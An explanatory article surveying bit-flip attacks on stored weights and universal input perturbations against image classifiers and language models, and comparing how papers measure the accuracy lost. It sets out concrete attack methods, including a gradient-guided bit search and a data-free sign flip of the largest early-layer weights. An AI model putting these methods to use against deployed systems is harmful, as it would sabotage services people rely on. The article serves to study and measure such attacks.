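# How to measure the severity of adversarial attacks on neural network accuracy

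## What does it mean to attack a network's accuracy?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change that makes a neural network fail. The attacker may change the data that goes into the network or the stored numbers that make it up. An attack on accuracy makes the network give the right answer less often. Flipping a few bits in a model with millions of parameters can be enough, as can adding one faint pattern to every image. Judging the severity of an attack requires knowing how much accuracy the network loses, how big a change that took, and how much the attacker had to know beforehand. It also matters whether the same attack would work on another model, or on a real machine instead of in a simulation.

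### Classifiers and their accuracy

Much of this research concerns image classifiers, which take an image and output one label from a fixed list. A classifier is made of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by its own weights, sums the results and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

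The weights and some other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the error on labelled examples. After that they stay constant, and the computer loads them into memory whenever it runs the model. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), an early study of bit flips, covers networks ranging from 21,840 parameters, for recognising handwritten digits, to 138 million, for sorting photographs.

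A test set is a collection of labelled inputs that played no part in training. Clean accuracy is the share of them that the network classifies correctly when there is no attack. Two common test sets are CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 small colour test images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes (strictly a validation set, but attack papers use it for testing). Hong and colleagues' VGG16 network reached 91.34% on CIFAR-10, and their ResNet-50 network reached 76.13% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is "top-1" accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct only if the right label has the highest score. The same ResNet-50 has a "top-5" accuracy of 92.86%, which accepts the right label anywhere among the five highest scores.

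These percentages mean little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the inputs. Guessing gets 10% with ten equally common classes and 0.1% with 1,000, which is why *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes an ImageNet network that has fallen to 0.1% as a random output generator. That description is a bit loose, because a network that predictably gives the same answer to every image also scores exactly at chance on a balanced test set.

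When some classes are more common than others, always naming the most common class is more accurate than guessing at random. In *Detection of genetic cardiac diseases by Ca2+ transient profiles*, a study of signals from heart cells, random guessing among the four classes gets 25%, but 233 of the 527 signals belong to the largest class, so always naming that class gets 44.2%. An attack that reduced a classifier to this one answer would leave it useless but still 44% accurate. For unequal classes, *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* recommends the share of the most common class as a better baseline than chance. An attack can also take accuracy below chance, in principle to zero, by pushing each input towards some wrong class.

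### What one flipped bit does to a weight

A computer stores each weight as a short string of bits, and the number format determines how much damage a single flip can do.

Quantization means storing a network's weights in few bits, mainly to save memory. For example, Tesla's self-driving chip stores all its network weights as 8-bit integers, according to *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In the usual 8-bit scheme, all the weights in a layer share one scale, equal to the layer's largest absolute weight divided by 127. The computer divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. To use the weight, it multiplies the stored number by the scale.

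The eight bits do not count equally. In two's complement, the standard encoding for signed integers, the top bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 85 is therefore stored as 01010101, or 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. Flipping the top bit subtracts 128, which leaves −43. If the scale is 0.01, the weight changes from 0.85 to −0.43. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change the weight to 0.84, a difference probably too small to notice.

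Flipping a weight's top bit always changes the weight by 128 times the scale, which is the largest change a single flip can make in this format. The largest weight in the layer is 127 times the scale, so the change is slightly bigger than the largest weight.

Whether a flipped bit changes a label depends on the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues work through a toy case with 4-bit weights and two classes. For one input, the last layer receives the numbers 0 and 1, and the two classes score 0 and −0.14, so the first class wins. One weight in that layer is stored as the integer −1, or 1111 in four bits. Flipping its top bit gives 0111, or 7, which changes the scaled weight from −0.14 to 1. The second class now scores 1 and wins. This weight multiplies the second incoming number, so the flip would change nothing for any input where that number is 0.

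Networks that nobody has quantized usually keep their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and here the range of possible damage is far wider. The format is scientific notation in base 2. One bit *s* gives the sign, eight bits hold an exponent *e*, and 23 bits hold a fraction *m*:

value = (−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *m*/2^23)

The number 1.5 is stored with an exponent of 127, which represents 2^0 = 1, and a fraction of one half. Flipping the sign bit gives −1.5. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the value by about 0.0000001. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the stored exponent from 127 to 255, which the standard reserves for infinity and for "not a number", a code for results that make no sense. Here the result is "not a number". The usual formula would give 1.5 × 2^128, which is above the format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10^38. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng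 and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly gives the result as roughly 3.1 × 10^38. The practical effect is much the same as that of such a large value, or worse, because arithmetic on "not a number" generally yields "not a number", so the fault spreads to whatever the weight feeds into.

Smaller weights remain finite but become extremely large. Hong and colleagues use the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2^−3. Flipping the top exponent bit changes it to 1.25 × 2^125, or about 5 × 10^37. The same flip multiplies any ordinary weight between 0 and 1 by 2^128. For a weight of 2 or more, the top exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the weight to almost zero.

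Because of this difference between the formats, Rakin and colleagues chose to attack quantized networks. They considered floating-point networks too easy a target, since in their simulation flipping a single exponent bit in a randomly chosen weight could ruin the network. In a quantized network, no weight can leave its range and most random flips do little, so an attacker has to search for the bits that matter.

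Rowhammer is the best-known way to flip bits in someone else's memory. It exploits a weakness of ordinary computer memory (DRAM) in which repeated access to some rows of memory cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. The attacker does not need permission to write to the neighbouring rows.

### Changing the input instead

The other way to lower accuracy is to change the network's inputs instead of its weights. A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three values between 0 and 255. An input perturbation is a grid of small positive and negative numbers, of the same shape as the image, that the attacker adds to it.

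Papers usually limit a perturbation's size by limiting the change to any single pixel value. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) sets this limit at 12/255, which means that pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and none may change by more than 12 of the original 255 steps, just under 5% of the range. Papers write the limit on either scale. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) uses a limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, which *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives as 10/255. Size can also be measured in other ways, such as the perturbation's overall length as a vector. *Universal adversarial perturbations* also reports tests that capped this length at 2,000, when the average image had a length of about 50,000.

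A change of 4 or 5% per value is hard for a person to see, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. Suppose a network computed a weighted sum of them. If an attacker slightly raised every value with a positive weight and lowered every value with a negative weight, each change would increase the sum, and together the small changes would make a large difference. Real networks behave somewhat like a weighted sum when the input changes only slightly, and the survey lists this among several proposed explanations of why small perturbations work. It adds that these explanations do not extend easily to a single pattern that works on most images.

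A bit-flip budget allows large changes to a few of the network's millions of weights, whereas an input-perturbation budget allows tiny changes to nearly every input value.

### Three attacks, and two meanings of "universal"

An **adversarial example** is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network labels it differently (NIST, 2025). The attacker must compute a new alteration, or perturbation, for each input. In its basic version, the attack also requires full knowledge of the model.

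An attacker computes a **universal perturbation** once, then attacks each new image by adding it to the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it by two conditions: the perturbation *v* stays within the size limit, and for most images *x* the network gives *x* + *v* a different label from *x*. The attacker chooses in advance what fraction counts as "most". The definition requires only that the label change, so the new label may be correct if the network misclassified *x*.

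A **fixed bit-flip sequence** is a list of exact positions in the stored parameters of one model. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) formalizes this as choosing *k* different positions in the string of all *B* parameter bits and inverting only the bits there. For the quantized ResNet-18 that Rakin and colleagues attacked, *B* is about 93 million. The word "sequence" fits because Rakin and colleagues' method finds the bits one at a time, each with the earlier flips already in place, though the order no longer matters once all the flips are done. Such a search can also flip a bit back. In one of their trials, 23 flips left only 21 bits different from the original.

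A "universal" perturbation can mean one that works across inputs or one that works across models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues include the first meaning in their definition. They tested the second by computing a perturbation on one network and trying it on five others. It transferred to some extent, though it always worked less well than on the original network, and on that basis they called their perturbations "doubly universal". Later writers sometimes merge the two meanings. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), for example, says in passing that universal perturbations mislead "multiple inputs and models".

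A perturbation that works on many images does not necessarily work on many networks. Huang and colleagues call the first property cross-data transfer and the second cross-model transfer. They consider cross-data transfer inherent in a universal perturbation, but treat cross-model transfer as something to engineer. They attack CLIP encoders, which are networks that match images with text, and compute their perturbations against a pool of up to 64 different encoders because one computed on a single model may not transfer well. A perturbation made for a single image may well fool a different network on that image, but there is no reason to expect it to work on other images.

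The damage from bit flips, by contrast, is universal in the first sense without any extra effort, because every input passes through the altered network (though not every label has to change, as in the toy network above). Bit flips are harder to make universal in the second sense. A bit position identifies the same parameter only in models with the same layout, and even there flipping it may have a different effect. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, point out that two models with the same layout still have their own scales if they are quantized separately. Flipping the top bit of a given weight changes it by 128 times the scale in both models, so if one scale is twice the other, the change is also twice as large.

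## Which number best expresses the accuracy lost?

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 test images into ten equally common classes and gets 800 right. An attacker then flips some of the classifier's bits, or adds one pattern to every image. The classifier still gets 200 of those 800 images right, but gets the other 600 wrong. Of the 200 it originally got wrong, it now gets 20 right by luck, gives 120 a different wrong label, and gives 60 the same wrong label. It now gets 220 images right, so its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 22%.

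Depending on the definition they use, researchers could report the damage from this one attack as 58, 72.5, 74, 75 or 78%.

### Measures that compare two accuracies

The accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the network gets right after the attack, here 22%. The error rate is the rest, 78%. The absolute drop is the difference between the two accuracies:

absolute drop = clean accuracy − accuracy under attack = 80 − 22 = 58 percentage points

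The drop in percentage points is the easiest figure to interpret, because a 58-point drop means 58 more mistakes for every hundred inputs. But it doesn't show the network's original accuracy. A 10-point drop from 95% to 85% triples the number of mistakes, while one from 60% to 50% raises it by only a quarter.

Much of the bit-flip literature instead uses the relative accuracy drop (RAD), which Hong and colleagues define as:

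RAD = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy = 58 / 80 = 72.5%

Galil and colleagues use the same formula under the name "accuracy reduction".

The two kinds of drop are easy to confuse, since an "accuracy drop of 10%" from 80% could mean a fall to 70% or to 72%. Hong and colleagues count a flip as damaging if the RAD is above 0.1, which their abstract describes as an accuracy drop greater than 10%. Their AlexNet network on ImageNet, which starts at 56.52%, reaches that threshold after losing about 5.7 points, while their best digit recogniser, which starts at 99.05%, has to lose about 9.9. When Galil and colleagues write that two flips reduce a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 99.8%, they can't mean percentage points, because the copy of ResNet-50 that Hong and colleagues tested started at only 76.13%.

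A relative drop can also look serious when the model already performed poorly. Galil and colleagues apply their formula to average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model finds and outlines objects in a picture. One flipped bit reduced the outlining score of the model YOLOv8-seg from 0.05 to 0.01. That is a relative reduction of 77.8%, more than in the example above, but the model could barely outline objects before the attack.

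A relative drop has no units, so it can put different kinds of score on one scale. Huang and colleagues chose it because they tested their universal perturbations on classification, image captioning and question answering, which each have their own scoring system.

### Measures that follow each image

Two accuracies don't reveal which images changed. For that, researchers have to compare the network's answers image by image. One common measure looks only at the images that the network first got right:

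success among first-correct inputs = (first right, now wrong) / (first right) = 600 / 800 = 75%

This is slightly higher than the RAD of 72.5%, and the difference comes from the 20 lucky images. The RAD subtracts gains from losses:

RAD = (images lost − images gained) / (first right) = (600 − 20) / 800 = 72.5%

The two measures are equal if the attack can't correct any mistakes. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, arrange this by attacking only the images that the network first classified correctly and counting all the others as wrong. They then have a simple identity:

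accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

In the example this gives 80% × 0.25 = 20%, not 22%, so even "accuracy under attack" depends on a convention. This convention makes sense when the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image, because there is no reason to alter an image the network already gets wrong. It makes less sense for a fixed set of bit flips or a universal perturbation, since these affect every input, including those whose classification they happen to correct.

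The fooling rate in its original sense ignores the true labels altogether:

fooling rate = (images whose label changes) / (all images) = (600 + 20 + 120) / 1,000 = 74%

The fooling rate can be measured without labeling the test images, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. In the example, with a clean accuracy of 80% and a fooling rate of 74%, the accuracy under attack could be anything from 6% to 46%. It would be 6% if all 740 changed predictions were originally right, and 46% if 200 of the changes corrected all of the network's original mistakes. The high end is unrealistic, especially with many classes, since an attack rarely produces the right label by accident. But some of the changes will usually be from one wrong label to another, and those don't reduce accuracy.

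### One name for several measures

People came to treat these definitions as interchangeable partly because they agree when a network is very accurate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three ways to define an adversarial example: the network gives the altered input a label that differs from the one it gave the original, a label that is wrong for the altered input, or a label that is wrong for the original. They note that the three are nearly equivalent if the classifier is usually right and the change is too small to alter what the image shows.

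The term "fooling rate" has been ambiguous from early on. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count changed labels, but they write the rate as "Err" in their algorithm and describe the affected images as misclassified. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) also counts changed labels. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on radar image classifiers, cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the term but calculates success only among inputs the model classified correctly before the attack.

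This makes almost no difference to Lemeire and colleagues' results. The gap between the two measures can't exceed the share of inputs that the network first got wrong, and the classifiers they attacked have test accuracies between 98.8% and 99.7%, so the gap is limited to about one percentage point. The network in the example starts at 80% accuracy, so the gap could be as large as 20 points, although it is only one.

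"Attack success rate" (ASR) is worse because papers calculate it differently. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through the audio track on models that also process images and text, counts successes only among inputs the model got right before the attack, so that the model's own mistakes do not inflate the rate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do the same. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), a study of networks that recognise radio transmitters from their signals, divides all wrong answers by all test signals. This gives the error rate under attack, which is 78% in the example and would be 20% even if the attack did nothing.

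*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) also seems to use the error rate. Its printed formula compares the correct label with the altered input itself rather than with the model's prediction, which is presumably a misprint. The benchmark covers tables of data such as census records, and its models' clean accuracy ranges from 63.7% to 97.4%. If the formula is meant to give the error rate, an attack that changed nothing would have a "success rate" of 36.3% against the least accurate model and 2.6% against the most accurate.

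Sometimes a paper's wording fits more than one measure. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) counts an untargeted attack as successful if the model gives the image a different label from "the original one", which could mean the true label or the label the model gave before the attack.

Huang and colleagues define their "non-targeted ASR" as clean score minus attacked score, divided by clean score, which is the RAD formula. Their figures for universal perturbations are therefore on the same scale as the RAD figures for bit flips, and are not directly comparable with most other attack success rates. A few of their values are negative, such as −0.9% for one older perturbation on a captioning task, because the score rose slightly under attack. This could not happen with a success rate that measures a share of cases.

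Attack success rate (ASR) changes meaning again when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. *T-BFA* (2020) describes a bit-flip attack that makes a network give every image the same chosen label, and ASR there means the share of images that get this label. At 100% ASR on CIFAR-10, accuracy is 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to the chosen class. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) also reports 100% ASR, but its attack is designed to change the answer only for selected inputs. In its ImageNet tests, overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.06%. Two attacks with the same ASR can therefore cause very different losses of accuracy.

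For the same attacks, Filus and Cruz-Duarte report both the fooling rate (the share of images whose label changed) and the targeted success rate (the share that received the target label). When the target label was similar in meaning to the true one, the fooling rate averaged about 80% or more, but the targeted success rate was only 46–56%. When the target was very dissimilar, the average fooling rate was still 77–80%, while the targeted success rate fell to 39–44%. The fooling rate alone barely shows that the attacker's task had become harder.

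### Chance limits how high RAD can go

A network whose answers have become pure guesses is useless, but it still gets some inputs right. Its RAD is therefore below 100%:

RAD at chance = 1 − (chance level / clean accuracy)

Chance accuracy hardly affects the RAD when there are 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50 that fell from 76.13% to the chance level of 0.1% would have an RAD of 0.999. The effect is noticeable with ten classes. A CIFAR-10 network that fell from 95.9% to 11.2%, just above the chance level of 10%, would have an RAD of 0.88. A language model that starts at 47.1% on questions with four possible answers can fall to the chance level of 25% and still have an RAD of only 0.47.

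The last case occurred in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They tested Llama-2-7B, a language model with exactly this clean accuracy, on 1,140 four-choice questions. They flipped one bit at a time, using 64 bits selected by a search method named AttentionBreaker. For 63 of the 64 bits, the RAD was between 0.1 and 0.5, which suggests moderate damage. But 61 of the 64 flips raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 8.43 to 1,000 or more.

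The model's answers were much worse than the RAD suggests. For 60 of the 64 bits, its most likely output was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. If Wang and colleagues had marked all those outputs wrong, accuracy would have been at most 10% and the RAD at least 0.79. They must therefore have scored the model on whichever of the four letters it rated most likely, even when another output was more likely still. A broken model scored this way still gets about a quarter of the questions right.

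Mistral-7B starts at 64.1% on the same questions, so a fall to chance would give it an RAD of 0.61. Of the 64 bit flips that AttentionBreaker selected for it, 62 led to an RAD of at least 0.5. Mistral looks far more fragile than Llama by RAD but slightly less fragile by perplexity, which only 48 of the flips raised to 1,000 or more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the damage varies between models, but they don't discuss chance. I would not read much into the difference in RAD, because most of it is what we'd expect if both models had been reduced to guessing.

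Open-ended questions largely remove this limit, because guessing earns almost nothing. Wang and colleagues flipped the same 64 bits in three models that combine Llama-2 with an image encoder and answer free-form questions about pictures. All 64 flips now gave an RAD of at least 0.5. These models' weights also differ from Llama's, so the lower chance score may not fully explain the higher RADs. Galil and colleagues tested another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 50 open-ended maths problems. Two flips cut its accuracy from 78% to 0%, an RAD of 1.

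Differences in RAD between datasets can also come from differences in chance accuracy. Huang and colleagues' strongest perturbation has an RAD of 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A fall to chance gives an RAD of 88.9% for a network that starts at 90% accuracy on ten classes, and 98.6% for one that starts at 70% on 100 classes. The perturbation may therefore have been about equally damaging on both datasets.

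A high chance level also widens the gap between RAD and the success rate among first-correct inputs, which was small in the ten-class example. If Llama got 471 of 1,000 four-choice questions right and an attack then reduced it to guessing, about 118 of the 471 would stay right, for a success rate of 75%. But about 132 of the other 529 would become right by luck, bringing the total correct to 250 and the RAD down to 47%.

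### Correcting for chance

A simple remedy is to measure the loss against the accuracy that the network had above chance:

chance-corrected drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − chance level)

In the example, the attack lowers accuracy by 58 percentage points, and a fall to chance would be 70 points, so the attack removes 58 / 70 = 82.9% of the accuracy above chance. Dividing the RAD by the RAD at chance (72.5 / 87.5) gives the same result. A fall to chance always scores 100%, whether the test has four possible answers or 1,000. Attack papers rarely report this figure, but readers can calculate it if a paper gives the accuracy before and after the attack and the number of classes.

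The table compares all the measures for the example network. The "no effect" column is for an attack that changes nothing, and the last column is for one that turns every answer into a random guess.

| Measure | Calculation | No effect | Example attack | Pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | right answers / all inputs | 80% | 22% | 10% |
| Error rate | wrong answers / all inputs | 20% | 78% | 90% |
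| Absolute drop | clean − attacked | 0 points | 58 points | 70 points |
| RAD | (clean − attacked) / clean | 0% | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| Success among first-correct | first right, now wrong / first right | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| Fooling rate | changed labels / all inputs | 0% | 74% | 90% |
| Chance-corrected drop | (clean − attacked) / (clean − chance) | 0% | 82.9% | 100% |

The correction becomes unstable when a network is barely better than guessing. For a model that starts at 27% on four-choice questions, losing one point is a corrected drop of 50%. The correction also depends on what counts as chance. If a classifier of the heart-cell signals from the previous section fell from 80% to 44.2%, the corrected drop would be 65% measured against random guessing (25%) and 100% measured against always naming the largest class (44.2%).

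Accuracy can fall below chance, and an attack that perturbs each image separately can reduce it to zero. Rakin and colleagues found that their attack, which flips bits in a network's weights, could not do this, so they counted a CIFAR-10 network as broken once its accuracy fell below 11%. This may be because a network with altered weights would still have to recognise the images well enough to avoid the right answer every time.

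Bit flips can nevertheless take accuracy some way below chance. In *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024) attacked two networks that recognise handwritten digits. Most of their methods levelled off at an RAD near 0.90, which they equate with random guessing. But on the smaller network, an exhaustive search for the most harmful bits reached 0.97 with 35 flips. Accuracy must then have been 3% or less, and the chance-corrected drop about 108%. With 140 flips the RAD fell to 0.89, but the network was hardly more useful, because its accuracy had only returned to roughly that of guessing. Levy and colleagues attribute the decline in RAD to flips that work against one another.

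### Which measure to use

Accuracy under attack, error rate, absolute drop, RAD and chance-corrected drop all rank attacks on one model and one test set in the same order, because clean accuracy and the chance level are constant. Only measures that track each image's prediction before and after the attack can give a different order. Suppose a second attack on the example network made 590 of the 800 right answers wrong and corrected no mistakes. It would rank as more severe than the first attack by accuracy, which would be lower at 21%, but less severe by success rate among first-correct inputs, which would be 73.75% instead of 75%.

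Someone who runs a system mainly needs the accuracy under attack and the absolute drop, because these show how many mistakes users will face. The attack's success rate on inputs the network originally got right is better for judging how reliably the attack breaks correct answers, though it leaves out any mistakes that the attack corrects. The fooling rate is useful when the inputs are unlabelled, or when any change of answer is a problem. The error rate under attack is a poor measure of the attack unless it is reported with the clean error rate.

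RAD works well for comparing models when there are hundreds of classes or the questions are open-ended. When there are few possible answers, the chance-corrected drop is fairer, at least for attacks that tend to reduce a network to guessing. In either case, a paper should also give the accuracy before and after the attack, because readers can't recover these from the RAD alone. On four-choice questions, an RAD of 50% could mean a fall from 90% to 45%, which leaves the model with almost a third of its advantage over guessing, or a fall from 50% to 25%, which is no better than guessing.

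## How much accuracy can a fixed sequence of bit flips destroy?

A short sequence of bit flips can destroy nearly all of a network's accuracy. Researchers have reduced image classifiers to random guessing with between one and a few dozen flips, and several large language models to 0% accuracy with a single flip. The number of flips needed depends on the format of the weights and on how well the attacker chooses the bits. Nobody can test every combination of bits in a large network, so a better method of choosing them may need fewer flips than the published counts.

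### One flip in a floating-point network

In 2019 Hong and colleagues studied how many of a network's parameters would let an attacker do serious damage by flipping a single bit. In eight small networks that recognise handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured accuracy after each flip. The same test on the largest of their 19 networks would have taken about 942 days, so for the larger networks they flipped only exponent bits and measured accuracy on a tenth of the test images. For the five ImageNet networks, they flipped only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

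In most of the networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip caused an RAD above 0.1. Most networks also had a parameter where one flip removed over 90% of the accuracy. According to the paper's introduction, all 19 did, but the abstract has "most". The abstract's version is more plausible because the six CIFAR-10 networks started with accuracies between 80% and 91%, and losing over 90% of that would have left them slightly below the chance level of 10%.

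The damage came mainly from exponent bits that changed from 0 to 1, which makes a weight enormous. Only about half of the parameters were vulnerable, because most of these networks replace every negative sum with zero before passing it on. An enormous negative weight usually produces a negative sum and so does little harm, while an enormous positive weight produces an enormous positive sum that outweighs everything else in the later layers. When Hong and colleagues let negative sums through in one digit recogniser, the share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50% to 99%.

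Limiting how large a network's values can get removed most of the vulnerability to bit flips. Hong and colleagues capped the output of each layer in AlexNet at the largest value it reached on clean images, which cut the share of vulnerable parameters from 47% to 5% with no loss of clean accuracy. In a digit recogniser with 8-bit weights, none of the 62,600 parameters was vulnerable to a single flip.

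### Searching for the right bits in a quantized network

Quantized networks can still be vulnerable, despite that last result. In the same year, Rakin and colleagues reduced the ImageNet accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.5% (69.8% before quantization) to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. A hundred random flips lowered the same network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the damage came from the choice of bits.

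Their search relies on the network's loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls when some quantity changes slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker uses them to make it rise:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit.
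2. In each layer, take the bit with the largest gradient, flip it, measure the loss, and flip it back.
3. Compare the layers, and permanently flip the one bit that raised the loss most.
4. Start again with the altered network, and stop when accuracy is close to chance.

The attacker needs the weights and a small batch of images (256 for ImageNet), but not the correct labels, because the search measures the loss against the answers the network gave before the attack.

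The gradient for a bit is the gradient for its weight, multiplied by the layer's scale and the bit's place value. In an 8-bit weight, the top bit's gradient is 128 times as large in magnitude as the lowest bit's. If the loss rises as a bit increases, flipping the bit helps the attacker only if it is currently 0. The trial flips in the second step are useful because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas flipping a high bit changes a weight a lot.

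Rakin and colleagues ran the search five times on each ImageNet network, using different images each time. The median was 17 flips for AlexNet and 11 each for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Smaller numbers are possible because the search takes the best single flip at each step and never tests pairs. Galil and colleagues compared attacks on an 8-bit ResNet-50 and reported that the same search reached an RAD of 99.7% with five flips, and that one of their own methods reached 99.4% with one flip.

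The resulting list of bits is specific to one set of weights. Each choice depends on the bit's current value, all the flips made before it, and the gradient, which depends on every other weight in the network. The list may still damage a similar network, but the search does not ensure that.

A network can have more than one damaging list of bit flips. For an 8-bit ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, five batches of images led to lists of 6, 10, 11, 13 and 22 flips, and each list reduced accuracy to below 11%.

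### Flipping signs without data or a search

Galil and colleagues found that an attacker often doesn't need the search. Their simplest method sorts the weights in a network's first ten layers by absolute size and flips the sign bits of the largest. The attacker needs no images and never has to run the network. A stronger variant runs the network once on random noise, computes one set of gradients, and ranks each weight by its size plus an estimate of its effect on the output.

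Hong and colleagues had dismissed sign flips because most weights lie between −1 and 1, and changing the sign of such a weight moves it by at most 2, which seemed too little to cause severe damage. But they had tested sign bits only in their digit recognisers. In the larger networks they flipped only exponent bits, so they could not have found a damaging sign flip there.

The case for choosing large weights comes from an old approximation that researchers use to decide which weights they can safely delete. If one weight changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by roughly

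change in loss ≈ *g*δ + ½*H*δ²

where *g* is the slope of the loss and *H* is its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope itself changes. Training should end near a low point of the loss, where *g* is close to zero. Flipping the sign of a weight *w* turns it into −*w*, so δ is −2*w*, and

change in loss ≈ ½*H*(−2*w*)² = 2*w*²*H*

If the curvature *H* is the same, flipping a weight of 0.5 raises the loss 100 times as much as flipping a weight of 0.05. An attacker who only reads the stored weights knows each weight *w* but not *H*, so Galil and colleagues assume that *H* is about the same throughout a layer and choose weights by size.

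The approximation holds for small changes, but the method deliberately makes the largest ones. It compares weights from ten different layers, which a similar *H* within each layer doesn't justify. Galil and colleagues also derive a guaranteed minimum rise in the loss, but this requires the loss to curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Large networks usually have many directions in which the loss is almost flat, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

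The formula also treats each flip separately, although flips can interact. Many image classifiers use kernels, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to a pattern such as an edge. In a MobileNetV3-Large network, two sign flips caused an RAD of 81%. A third flip in the same kernel as an earlier one brought the RAD down to 47%, whereas a third flip in a different kernel raised it to 94%. If the two flipped weights in a kernel are *w*₁ and *w*₂, and they multiply the pixel values *x*₁ and *x*₂, the kernel's response changes by

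−2(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂)

Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and an edge detector has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. If the method flipped one weight on each side, the two changes to the output would have opposite signs and partly cancel. It therefore flips at most one weight per kernel.

I would treat 2*w*²*H* as a reason to try the largest weights first, not as a prediction of the damage. The evidence that the method works comes from experiments by Galil and colleagues, who tested both versions on 48 ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the RAD for six of them.

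| Network | Clean accuracy | Size only, 2 flips | Size only, 10 flips | One run on noise, 2 flips | One run on noise, 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 72% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ViT-Base | 85% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 6.6% | 51.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| AlexNet | 57% | 12.8% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 50.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 83% | 7.7% | 90.7% | 1.4% | 12.8% |
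| ResNet-152 | 78% | 9.1% | 32.4% | 9.1% | 32.4% |

The paper's best-known result is that two flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8%, from 80.4% to about 0.2% for the copy tested. This result comes from the version of the attack that runs the network once. With the version that never runs the network, two flips cut accuracy by only 6.6%. A separate comparison in the paper lists a 99.7% reduction for that version after eight flips, but the full results for the 48 networks list 40.8%.

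Galil and colleagues write that ten flips cut accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of the 48 networks, but their full results show 42 for each version of the attack. An attacker who could try both versions would cut accuracy by that much in 45 networks, all except EfficientNet-B7, EfficientNetV2-L and ResNet-152. Larger networks were not consistently harder to break.

Sign flips were sometimes more damaging than exponent flips. VGG-11 lost 92% of its accuracy after ten sign flips and 54% after ten flips of the top exponent bit, while ResNet-18 lost 71% and 99.9%, respectively. Hong and colleagues' finding about negative sums may partly explain the mixed results, because a ranking by absolute size includes large negative weights, and making these enormous often has little effect.

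Sign flips also damage networks that find objects in pictures. One flip reduced the average precision of Mask R-CNN, a widely used object detector, from 0.38 to 0.01. In one picture, the detector still outlined a dog accurately after a single flip but mislabeled it. Galil and colleagues had altered only the part of the network that extracts visual features, not the part that draws the outlines.

### Why early layers often matter most

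An attack that flips the signs of a network's largest weights can do almost no damage if it chooses them from all layers. In ShuffleNetV2, a small image classifier, the largest weights are in the late layers, and flipping the signs of the top five removed 0.39% of the accuracy. When Galil and colleagues restricted the choice to the first ten layers, a single flip removed 93.9%. Five flips in the last five layers removed 1.14%.

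Rakin and colleagues had seen the same pattern in VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Twenty flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, but twenty in the last layer left it at 85%.

The early layers of an image classifier detect edges and textures, and all the later layers build on their output. A kernel also applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one wrong weight distorts the result everywhere. But a weight in the last layer usually affects the score of only one class.

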